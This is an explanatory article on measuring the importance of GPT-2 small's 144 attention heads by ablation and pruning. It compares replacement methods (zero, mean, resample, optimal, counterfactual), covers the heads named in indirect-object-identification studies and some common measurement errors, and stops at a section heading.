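# How much each attention head in GPT-2 small matters: ablation and pruning

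## What are GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and what does ablating one mean?

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI described in 2019. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. It is much smaller than current models, but researchers who study the insides of neural networks still commonly study it because so much earlier work has examined its parts. Those parts include 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. To find out how much a head matters, researchers usually ablate it, which means removing its output, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text.

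### From tokens to a prediction

The model works on tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four models, each with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of up to 1,024 tokens. The smallest has 12 layers and, by the paper's count, 117 million parameters (later papers usually put it at 124 million).

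At each token position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. In each layer, 12 attention heads each add a vector to it, and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that treats every position separately, adds another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Because nothing overwrites the stream, a later component can delete earlier information only by adding its negative. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns these into probabilities.

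GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144. The label LxHy means head y of layer x, with both counts starting at 0, so L4H11 is the twelfth head of the fifth layer.

### Inside one head

Each attention head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices, which *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists as 768 by 64 each.

The query matrix compresses the stream vector at i to a query of 64 numbers. The key matrix compresses the vector at each position j up to and including i to a key of the same size. The dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), gives a score. A softmax over j turns the scores into weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. Positions after i get no weight, since they hold the tokens the model has to predict. When A(i, j) is large, the head "attends" from i to j.

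The value matrix, meanwhile, turns the stream at each position j into a vector v(j), also of 64 numbers. The head averages these using the weights:

r(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j), summed over all j ≤ i

Finally, the output matrix expands r(i) to 768 numbers, and the model adds them to the stream at position i. The query and key matrices determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head adds to the stream. For instance, a head that puts nearly all its weight on j = i − 1 copies something about each token to the position after it.

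In practice the software doesn't run the heads one by one. Each layer lays its 12 results end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and show that the arithmetic comes out the same:

W r = W₀r₀ + W₁r₁ + … + W₁₁r₁₁

This identity makes it meaningful to remove a single head. The head's contribution is a separate term in a sum, so an experimenter can change it without changing the other 11. The experimenter has to make the change before the multiplication. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing code that instead zeroed a block of 64 numbers in the layer's output, after the matrix had mixed the heads together. That removes part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution.

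Each attention head has four matrices with 196,608 weights in total, about 0.16% of the model's 124 million. All 144 heads together make up a little under a quarter of the model's weights.

### Loss, bits, nats and perplexity

A model's loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A token given probability 1 has a loss of 0, and one given probability ½ has a loss of 0.693. The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm is base 2, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats (15.6 bits).

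Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes it as the "exponentiated average negative log-likelihood". A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

For example, Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 37.50 for their smallest model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The natural logarithm of 37.50 is 3.62, so the loss is 3.62 nats, and dividing by 0.693 gives 5.23 bits. These figures are per word, because the calculation divides the total loss by the number of words in the benchmark, not the number of GPT-2 tokens. Ablation studies mostly average over tokens, so their baselines aren't comparable with this one without conversion. The loss also depends heavily on the choice of text. The same model has a perplexity of 29.41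 on WikiText-2 and 65.85 on the Penn Treebank, a difference of 0.8 nats.

If ablating a head raises the loss by d nats, it multiplies perplexity by e to the power d, so a rise of 0.03 nats means perplexity about 3% higher. For small increases like this, each hundredth of a nat adds about 1% to perplexity, so readers can compare studies that report loss with studies that report perplexity.

### Ablation importance

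The ablation importance of a head is a subtraction:

importance = loss of the ablated model − loss of the intact model

The experimenter must measure both losses on the same text. The head's measured importance also depends on what replaces its output, such as zero or the head's average output, so an importance figure is incomplete unless it comes with the text and the replacement used.

Wang, for example, replaced the output of L4H11 with its average and found that the loss on a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, rose by 0.03 nats. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) also uses the average as the replacement but reports changes in perplexity. Ablating L0H1 raised perplexity by 3.8% on tokens that had already occurred in the text and by 5.6% on new ones, or roughly 0.04 and 0.05 nats. Ablating L3H0 lowered it by 0.2% and 0.5%. These decreases are so small that they may amount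 to no effect, but a head's importance can be negative, meaning that the model predicts text better with the head ablated.

A model that had reached the lowest possible loss on its training text would have no head whose removal lowers the loss on that text. Zeroing a head's output has the same effect as setting its output matrix to zero, and replacing the output with a fixed average has the same effect as doing that and adding a constant to the layer's bias. Training could have produced either setting. GPT-2 small can still have such heads because its training stopped before the loss reached its minimum. Radford and colleagues note that all four GPT-2 models still underfit their training data and that held-out perplexity was still improving with more training. Researchers also tend to measure ablation on other text, where a behavior that lowered the training loss may raise the loss, and on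 samples small enough that a tiny increase in loss can show up as a decrease by chance.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gave an early hint that removing heads can help. It reports that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning, measured as how much better a model predicts late in a text than early on. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because that difference can also grow when the early predictions get worse.

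Prunability differs from single-head importance because it concerns how little the model suffers when heads are removed permanently, usually many at once. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) set the weights of 30% (about 43), 50% or 70% of GPT-2 small's heads to zero, without retraining. For a single head, this would be the same as replacing its output with zero. But if two heads do the same job, ablating either one may do no harm, while pruning both could do a lot, so a ranking of all 144 heads by individual importance isn't enough to choose which 50 to delete. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also points out, about earlier pruning work, that a head the model can spare overall may still do something specific on some task.

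### The indirect object task and the named heads

Researchers have proposed functions for some heads, and most of the heads' names come from one study of one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". (The Wang of the 2026 paper is a different person.) They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

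The main score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The average probability of "Mary" was only 49% because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The probability given to those other words affects the loss but not the logit difference.

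To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with unrelated names, let the change spread only along a chosen path through the network, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They found a circuit of 26 heads that kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when all the other heads were ablated.

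At the second "John" in the example, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads do this with help from previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads (S is the repeated subject, John) move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Two negative heads do the opposite, lowering the score of the name they attend to. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), both work the same way, by suppressing a token that the model is already predicting and that appears earlier in the text.

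| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Induction | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10; also L5H8 and L5H9 in the IOI circuit | Find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
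| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy the name they attend to into the prediction |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |
| Negative | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the score of a token that the model is about to copy |

The induction row merges two lists. Wang and colleagues (2022) identified L5H5 and L6H9 as induction heads and added L5H8 and L5H9 as "fuzzy" ones, whose attention patterns were harder to interpret. Wang (2026) fed the model blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the copy well only by looking back at the original block. The five heads that attended most strongly to the position after a token's earlier occurrence were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. Only L5H5 and L6H9 are on both lists. The lists can differ without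 contradiction because the 2022 study looked for heads that matter for IOI, while the 2026 study ranked heads by this attention pattern.

It is also uncertain which heads belong in some of the other rows. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found many more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads, and extended both labels to further heads in the top ten for each behaviour. L4H11's label is well supported, since it was one of the two highest-scoring previous-token heads on random text in 2022 and, in Wang's analysis of the weights, is the strongest source of input to the keys of every induction head. L3H0's label is doubtful, because *The Anxiety of Influence* reclassified it as a head with broad, unselective attention to earlier text, which would fit its near-zero importance.

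Researchers chose the 29 heads in the table, a fifth of the total, for their effect on a choice between two names or for how they attend on random tokens, not for their effect on average loss. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers and backup name movers also raise the score of the correct next token on repeated random sequences, so their effect isn't limited to sentences about Mary and John. Only ablation can settle whether they also affect the loss on ordinary text. It can also show whether a few of the 144 heads account for most of the damage or many contribute a little, and whether removing the named heads does the most damage.

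## What should replace a removed head's output?

Each head's output is one term in a sum, so removing a head means replacing its output with another vector, even if that vector is all zeros. This choice can determine the result. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of four heads with zeros more than doubled perplexity, while replacing them with their averages left it almost unchanged.

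### Five replacements

Write r(x) for the 64 numbers that a head computes at some position in text x, before the output matrix expands them. Write loss(x, a) for the model's loss on x when the experimenter sets those numbers to a and lets every later component recompute. X and X′ are two texts drawn independently from the same collection, and E[ ] is the average over such draws. The methods differ only in what they use for a:

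| Method | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a = 0 |
| Mean ablation | a = μ, where μ = E[r(X′)] |
| Resample ablation | a = r(X′), with a new X′ each time |
| Optimal ablation | a = a*, the constant that makes E[loss(X, a)] smallest |
| Counterfactual replacement | a = r(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited version of x |

The loss gap is then

gap = E[loss(X, a)] − E[loss(X, r(X))]

which is the ablation importance defined earlier, with the replacement written out.

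Zero ablation needs no data, while mean ablation needs a sample of text to average over. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation, which finds the replacement a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean and keeping the model's weights fixed.

Unlike the other replacements, a counterfactual replacement depends on x. For IOI, π swaps the names in the sentence for random other names and keeps the remaining words. A head that only tracks sentence structure would give nearly the same output on π(x) as on x, so its gap would be close to zero. This helps find the heads that handle names, but the replacement still carries much information about x. Li and Janson therefore call it a partial ablation, and reserve "total ablation" for methods whose replacement is independent of the input.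 Someone also has to decide what π should change. This is easy for sentences built from a template, but ordinary text has no obvious counterpart that differs in one relevant respect, so counterfactual replacement is hard to use for measuring average loss.

### Deletion and spoofing

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can harm the model in two ways. In deletion, later components lose the information about the input x that the head's true output carried. In spoofing, the replacement itself introduces misleading information.

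On the sentence about Mary and John, a name mover head normally copies "Mary" into the prediction. If an experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on a sentence about Alice and Tom, the model loses the contribution that favoured "Mary" (deletion). The replacement also pushes the model towards "Alice", a name that isn't in the original sentence (spoofing). Both effects raise the loss, but only deletion reflects what the head was contributing.

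Spoofing can also happen when the replacement doesn't point to any particular wrong answer. If the replacement conflicts with what the other components have computed, later layers receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, so they may not respond to it sensibly.

Li and Janson give a small example of how much the two effects can differ. A classifier receives one of two inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, giving the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information is removed and the rest of the classifier properly accounts for its absence, the classifier should give each label a probability of ½, for a loss of 0.693 nats. If the component instead produces its output for the other input, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite.

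Replacing a head's output with zero can give later layers an unusual input, because a head may output nearly the same non-zero vector on almost every text, and later layers have then learned to work with that vector present. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warned that a zero can carry a "strong idiosyncratic signal", and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model". As Li and Janson point out, zero would be more neutral in a network trained with whole components randomly switched off, though such training would also tend to make components duplicate each other's work. GPT-2's training did not switch off whole heads.

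Replacing a head's output with its mean usually gives later layers a less abnormal input than replacing it with zero, but it can still distort what they compute. For example, the mean over sentences about hundreds of different people may be a vector that no actual sentence produces.

### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant. The proof takes a few lines.

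Let G(a) = E[loss(X, a)], the average loss when the head outputs the constant a on every text. By definition, G(a*) ≤ G(a) for every a. Now let A be any replacement, possibly random, that is independent of the text. Hold A at one value a and average over texts, which gives G(a). Then average over the values of A:

E[loss(X, A)] = E[G(A)] ≥ G(a*)

The inequality holds because an average of numbers that are all at least G(a*) is also at least G(a*). Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the same inequality for the gaps. The inequality covers zero and mean ablation, where A is constant, and resampling, where A = r(X′).

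The first step requires A to be independent of the text X. Otherwise, holding A at a would restrict which texts X could be, and the average over them would no longer be G(a). The proof therefore doesn't cover counterfactual replacement, where A depends on the text and the gap can be smaller.

Li and Janson conclude that any damage another total ablation does beyond the optimal gap is due entirely to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about x and yet does less harm. This follows from their definitions, but it is less clear that the optimal gap measures how much the model relies on the head. Gradient descent searches for the constant that best repairs the damage, and that constant may bring out behaviour that the intact model never used. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but think it unlikely that a model would keep many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex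 task. It is safest to read the optimal gap as the minimum performance the model must lose when a head stops sending information about the text.

### What zero and resampling add to the cost of the mean

An approximation shows what drives the differences between the methods. Expand G around the mean output μ to second order:

G(a) ≈ G(μ) + gᵀ(a − μ) + ½ (a − μ)ᵀ H (a − μ)

Here g is the gradient of G at μ (the slope of the loss in each direction), H is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature of the loss), and Σ is the covariance matrix of the head's output across texts.

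Under resampling, a − μ averages to zero, so the slope term disappears. The average of (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ is Σ, so the curvature term becomes half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of HΣ. For zero ablation, a − μ is simply −μ. The optimal constant lies where the slope of the approximation is zero, provided the loss curves upwards in every direction. The extra costs relative to the mean are therefore:

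resample − mean ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

zero − mean ≈ −gᵀμ + ½ μᵀHμ

optimal − mean ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g

Resampling increases the loss more than mean ablation does when the head's output varies a lot in directions to which the loss is sensitive. This difference doesn't depend on the mean output μ, because shifting every output by the same amount leaves the covariance Σ unchanged. The difference between zero and mean ablation depends only on μ and the slope and curvature of the loss around it. Zero ablation might therefore make a head look essential even if it wrote exactly the same large vector on every text. Mean ablation would give that head an importance of exactly zero, because its output carries no information about the text.

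The term −gᵀμ can have either sign, so replacing a head's output with zero can also do less harm than replacing it with the mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that ablating to zero was significantly less damaging than ablating to the mean in convolutional networks trained to classify small images. A likely reason is that many units in such networks are off most of the time, so zero is a normal value for them and the mean is not.

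A small example with invented numbers shows all four methods. Suppose a head outputs a single number r, which is 2 on half of all texts and 4 on the other half, so its mean is 3 and its variance is 1. Replacing r with a value a raises the loss by ½h(a − r)², where h measures how sensitive the loss is on that text.

First suppose h is 0.04 on every text. The mean is always off by 1, which adds 0.02 to the loss. A resampled value is right half the time, which adds nothing, and off by 2 the other half, which adds 0.08, for an average of 0.04. Zero is off by 2 or 4, which adds 0.08 or 0.32, for an average of 0.20. The formulas give the same differences from the mean's result: ½ × 0.04 × 1 = 0.02 for resampling and ½ × 0.04 × 3² = 0.18 for zero.

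The loss could instead be nine times as sensitive on the texts where r is 4 (h = 0.072) as on the others (h = 0.008). The average h would still be 0.04.

| Replacement (invented example) | Loss gap, equal sensitivity | Loss gap, unequal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.200 | 0.296 |
| Mean | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Resample | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Optimal | 0.020 (at a = 3) | 0.007 (at a = 3.8) |

If the model is equally sensitive to errors on both kinds of text, no constant does better than the mean. If it is more sensitive to errors on the texts where the head outputs 4, the best constant is close to 4, and its gap is about a third of the mean's. If the head's two outputs were −1 and 1 instead, the mean would be 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation would be the same.

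Li and Janson prove that the mean is the best constant if everything after the head is linear and harm is measured as squared distance from the original output. Layer normalisation, attention and the MLPs all make GPT-2 small nonlinear, so the mean is not guaranteed to be close to the best constant. The second-order formulas are also approximations, and they are least reliable when the replacement is far from the mean, as zero can be.

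### A comparison on 156 components

Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small by ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, using IOI sentences.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
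| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

The gap here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the ablated model's prediction from the intact model's, not the rise in loss on the true next token. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the ablated model's. It is zero if the two predictions agree exactly and positive otherwise, so even a head whose removal improved the prediction would have a positive gap. Li and Janson prefer this measure partly because it needs less data, since a text contains only one actual next token at each position, while the intact model supplies a whole distribution to compare with. The average divergence would equal the average rise in loss if the intact model's probabilities were exactly right, but they aren't, and Li and Janson note that larger models predict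 text better than GPT-2 by more than 1 nat per token.

The order of the averages fits the approximation. Resampling raises the loss more than using the mean does, and using zero raises it more than either. But the optimal gap is less than a tenth of the mean gap on average, which couldn't happen if the loss were equally sensitive to errors on every sentence, as in the first column of the invented example. The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is the smallest of the four total ablations, but the size of the difference is an empirical finding. For the median component, using the best constant removes about two thirds of the mean gap and almost nine tenths of the zero gap.

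The averages and medians also give different pictures of counterfactual replacement. The median component's optimal gap is 88.9% of its counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is only about 12% of the average counterfactual gap. Some components must therefore have large counterfactual gaps and very small optimal ones. The averages pool heads with MLPs, so they don't show whether those components are heads, and the table doesn't give the gap of a typical head.

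The rank correlations measure how similarly two methods order the 156 components, with 1 meaning the same order. Zero ablation agrees least with counterfactual replacement, at 0.590, so the choice of replacement affects which components look important as well as how important they look. Optimal ablation agrees most. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since counterfactual replacement keeps most of the sentence intact and so avoids much of the spoofing. The support is limited because counterfactual replacement is also an imperfect measurement of each component's importance and can push the model towards a wrong name.

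These results also come from one narrow task. Because IOI sentences are built from a few templates, a head's average output over them contains what the templates have in common. An average over varied text would contain much less of this shared information, and the gaps between the methods could be larger or smaller.

The zero gap might have been larger if Li and Janson had not put a padding token in front of every sentence and left each head's output at that position intact. That output is the same for every sentence, so it carries no information about the input. But heads often attend to this first position when nothing else in the text gives them a strong signal, so what earlier heads write there can affect many later ones. An experiment that zeroed this output too would disrupt a fixed part of the model's computation and count the damage toward the head's importance.

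### Four induction heads, with zeros and with means

The study that reported the perplexity changes for L0H1 and L3H0 in the previous section also ablated heads in sets of four, once with zeros and once with means taken from 50 calibration sentences. It then measured perplexity on 100 sentences with repeated tokens and 100 without.

| Heads ablated together | Replacement | Perplexity, with repeats | Perplexity, without repeats |
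|---|---|---|---|
| Four induction heads | Zero | +151.5% | +212.2% |
| Four induction heads | Mean | +1.5% | −0.1% |
| L0H1, L0H5, L1H11, L3H0 | Zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |
| L0H1, L0H5, L1H11, L3H0 | Mean | +9.3% | +13.0% |

For the induction heads, the rises under zero ablation correspond to 0.92 and 1.14 nats, and the changes under mean ablation correspond to about 0.015 and −0.001 nats. The +1.5% change has a 95% confidence interval of −0.3% to +3.3%, so it is compatible with no effect. The results table identifies the heads only as four induction heads. They may be four of the five heads with the highest induction scores in Wang's ranking, but this is a guess.

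Zeros did more damage on sentences without repeats than on sentences with repeats. An induction head has little to copy when nothing repeats, so most of the damage must have come from something other than lost copying.

The second-order formula suggests what that could be. If each of the four heads writes a large vector that hardly changes from text to text, mean ablation leaves these vectors in place and zero ablation removes them. If the four average outputs also push later layers in the same direction, removing all four produces a shift four times as large as removing one. The curvature term grows with the square of the shift, so it becomes sixteen times as large rather than four. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give relevant components in later layers inputs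 outside their normal range, and that replacing its output with the mean is much less likely to do so.

The results for the control heads support the same explanation. The study also zeroed randomly chosen heads from the same layers as L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0, excluding induction heads, and the results varied enormously from one random choice to the next. So zeroing heads that do no induction can also change perplexity by a very large amount. If the experimenter also zeroed the outputs at the first position, that could have widened the gap, and a coding error could produce a similar one. More than one of these explanations could be true, and measuring the size of the four heads' average outputs would be a simple way to test the main one.

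Mean ablation had only a small effect, even though induction heads matter for copying. Wang found that ablating a group of heads that included all five top induction heads destroyed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's in-context copying. The test sentences probably explain much of the difference, because they repeat only a few words and leave little for an induction head to predict, whereas predicting a repeated block of random tokens depends on induction heads almost completely. The calibration sentences may also have resembled the test sentences, so the average outputs would have kept whatever the two sets had in common. The +1.5% is therefore good evidence about those sentences, but it may not hold for long documents, where names and phrases recur.

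For the other four heads, which respond to repeated tokens, changing the replacement can reverse the conclusion. The heads seem to matter only when a token has occurred before if their outputs are replaced with zeros, but with means they matter in both cases, and slightly more on sentences without repeats. Zeros are also not always the harsher choice in GPT-2 small. On sentences without repeats, zeros lowered perplexity by 0.3%, while means raised it by 13.0%.

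Results from other models are mixed too. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means, a difference well within the spread across samples. But in Gemma-2-2B, the LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports that zeroing one head cut the activity of an induction-related feature by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%.

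### Using the most common value

A head's average output may be a vector that it rarely produces. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed peak ablation, which replaces each number in the output with its most common value. To find that value, they sort the number's values across many inputs into narrow bins and take the centre of the fullest bin. The idea is that each number has a resting value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from that value adds noise to the residual stream.

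They tested it on four models other than GPT-2. In OPT 1.3B, which is about ten times the size of GPT-2 small, replacing a random half of the attention outputs raised the loss from 2.24 to 2.93 with peak values, 3.09 with means and 3.19 with zeros. Replacing them with outputs from random input raised it to between 4.26 and 4.89. The ordering was the same in Mistral 7B, but in an image model the differences between the three constants were not statistically significant. Most of the numbers they examined are centred on zero, which would explain why the three constants often perform alike.

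Peak ablation uses a constant, so its gap can't be smaller than the optimal constant's. Finding the peak values takes much less computation, though, because it requires a histogram rather than gradient descent. But the method treats each of a head's 64 numbers separately, and their most common values may never occur together.

### Which method suits which question

Zero ablation is the right way to measure what happens when a head is pruned and nothing else changes. It is a poor way to find out what information the head carries, because the result also includes the effect of removing the head's average output. A constant added to the layer's bias could restore that average with almost no extra computation.

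Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, which removes the variation between texts. It measures how much the model depends on that variation, which is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether a head does anything useful. The result depends on both the text used to compute the average and the text used to measure the loss. Optimal ablation finds the smallest possible increase in loss from removing the variation, but the experimenter has to run a separate optimisation for each head, and again for each new kind of text.

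Resampling shows what happens when the head's output carries information about the wrong text. The large spoofing effect is a drawback for measuring importance, but it can help find components that carry specific content. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared zeros with outputs from similar prompts in GPT-2 small. It ablated whole attention layers and MLPs at the last position of prompts about facts. Zero ablation ranked the first MLP ninth of 24, but replacing that MLP's output with its output from another prompt disturbed the answer more than twice as much as zeros did, measured by squared change. The paper's method ranked this MLP first.

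The algebra above helps explain how this can happen. Suppose the score depends linearly on a component's output, and let v be the variance of the component's contribution to the score and c its average contribution. Replacing the output with zeros then changes the score by an average squared amount of v + c². An independently drawn replacement gives 2v, because the true and replacement values both vary, so it is more disruptive than zeros when v is greater than c². Guo and colleagues chose similar prompts instead of independent ones, so the formula is only a rough guide to their results.

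Counterfactual replacement suits questions about a particular distinction, such as which heads carry the identity of the names in an IOI sentence. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) favour it in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, because it sets each component only to values the component would really produce. They used several kinds of replacement to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, and scored each circuit by how far its behaviour was from the full model's, so 0 is best. When they used a fast gradient-based approximation to ablation, the circuits found with counterfactual replacement scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. Random circuits scored 0.75.

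Optimal ablation has no advantage over the mean in Mueller and colleagues' test, whereas Li and Janson found that it left a 62% smaller gap for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections. The two tests scored circuits differently. Li and Janson scored each circuit with the kind of replacement used to find it, which favours optimal ablation because its constants are chosen to minimise the gap. Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with counterfactual replacement, which they note favours circuits found with that method. They also learned the optimal constants before searching for the circuit, while Li and Janson learned both together. Neither test shows which method best estimates how much a single head matters for the loss on ordinary text.

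## What can go wrong when one head's effect is measured?

The measurement can still go wrong after an experimenter chooses a replacement for a head's output. The simplest mistake is to overwrite the wrong numbers. In one test on GPT-2 small, this mistake led to a completely different set of five heads being ranked as most important.

### Before or after the output matrix

Suppose a layer has two heads, and each outputs a single number: r₀ = 2 for head 0 and r₁ = 3 for head 1. The output matrix turns these into the two numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream:

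first number = r₀ + 2r₁ = 2 + 6 = 8

second number = 3r₀ + r₁ = 6 + 3 = 9

Head 0 contributes (2, 6) and head 1 contributes (6, 3). To remove head 0, the experimenter sets r₀ to zero before the multiplication. The layer then outputs (6, 3), which is head 1's contribution. If the experimenter instead sets the first of the layer's two outputs to zero, the result is (0, 9). This keeps most of head 0's contribution (the 6 in the second number) and deletes most of head 1's.

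The mistake is easy to make in GPT-2 small because the matrix's input and output each have 768 numbers, so code that zeroes the first 64 runs without error on either one.

Juli Huang found this error in existing code and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Each test sequence had four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the score was the log-probability that the model gave to the fourth word. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads with and without the error. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head was in the top five of both. The two versions differed by 0.067 nats for the average head, while correctly removing a head lowered the score by only about 0.03 nats on average. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and again no head was in both top fives.

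A ranking made with misplaced zeros is therefore close to worthless, at least on this task. The error is easy to catch. Before each experiment, Huang's code checks that the ablation changes only one head's numbers at the input to the output matrix.

Even when an ablation is correctly placed, the experimenter must choose how later layers respond to it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* distinguishes a full ablation, in which everything downstream is recomputed, from a pattern-preserving ablation, in which the experimenter saves every head's attention pattern from an intact run and reuses those patterns in the ablated run. A pattern-preserving ablation can change what later heads copy, but not where they attend. It would therefore miss much of the importance of a previous-token head such as L4H11, which matters largely because its output helps determine where induction heads attend.

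### What the score can register

Accuracy counts how often the right answer is the model's top choice. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, which left room for accuracy to fall, but accuracy could still miss a head's effect. The right word's average log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five heads with the largest effects lowered that log-probability by 0.41 nats on average. This would reduce a 44% probability to 29%, which may well still be the highest among 50,257 tokens.

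Log-probability reflects such changes. It also works on the addition problems, because its average there of −7.44 (a probability of about 1 in 1,700) could still go lower. Accuracy can also exaggerate a head's role. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when many components contribute to an answer, the one that pushes it over the threshold can look like the only one that matters.

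Plain probability also has a floor, which can hide a negative head's effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that "Mary" was no longer the right answer. They then put back one head's output from the original sentence. Restoring a negative head should make "Mary" less likely, but the probability of "Mary" was already only 0.03. Restoring L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their threshold of two standard deviations from the average head. The logit difference detected L11H10, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust that score most when scores disagree. But calculating it requires a particular wrong answer to compare with, which ordinary text doesn't have.

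For ordinary text, the choice is mainly between the loss on the true next token and the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. An invented example with only two possible next tokens shows how they differ:

| Probability of the true token, intact → ablated | Change in loss (nats) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.4 | +0.223 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 → 0.6 | −0.182 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 → 0.0005 | +0.693 | 0.0002 |

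The ablation makes the prediction worse in the first row and better in the second, but the divergence is the same in both. In the last row, the model gave the actual next token a probability near zero before the ablation. Halving that probability adds a lot to the loss but barely changes the prediction as a whole.

In *Copy Suppression*, researchers reduced L10H7 to the one mechanism they thought explained it and measured how much of the head's effect remained. They found that 76.9% remained by divergence and 82% by average loss, but only 45% by average absolute change in loss. The last two can differ this much because a head's helpful and harmful effects cancel in the average loss. L10H7 hurts the prediction on almost as many tokens as it helps. L8H10 and L9H5 hurt it on most tokens but still help on average, counting only their direct effect on the final output, which excludes effects that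 pass through later components.

Average loss is the right score for whether a head helps the model predict text. It is useful to measure divergence too, because a head with a large divergence and almost no effect on average loss is changing many predictions, improving some and worsening others.

### How many tokens a small effect needs

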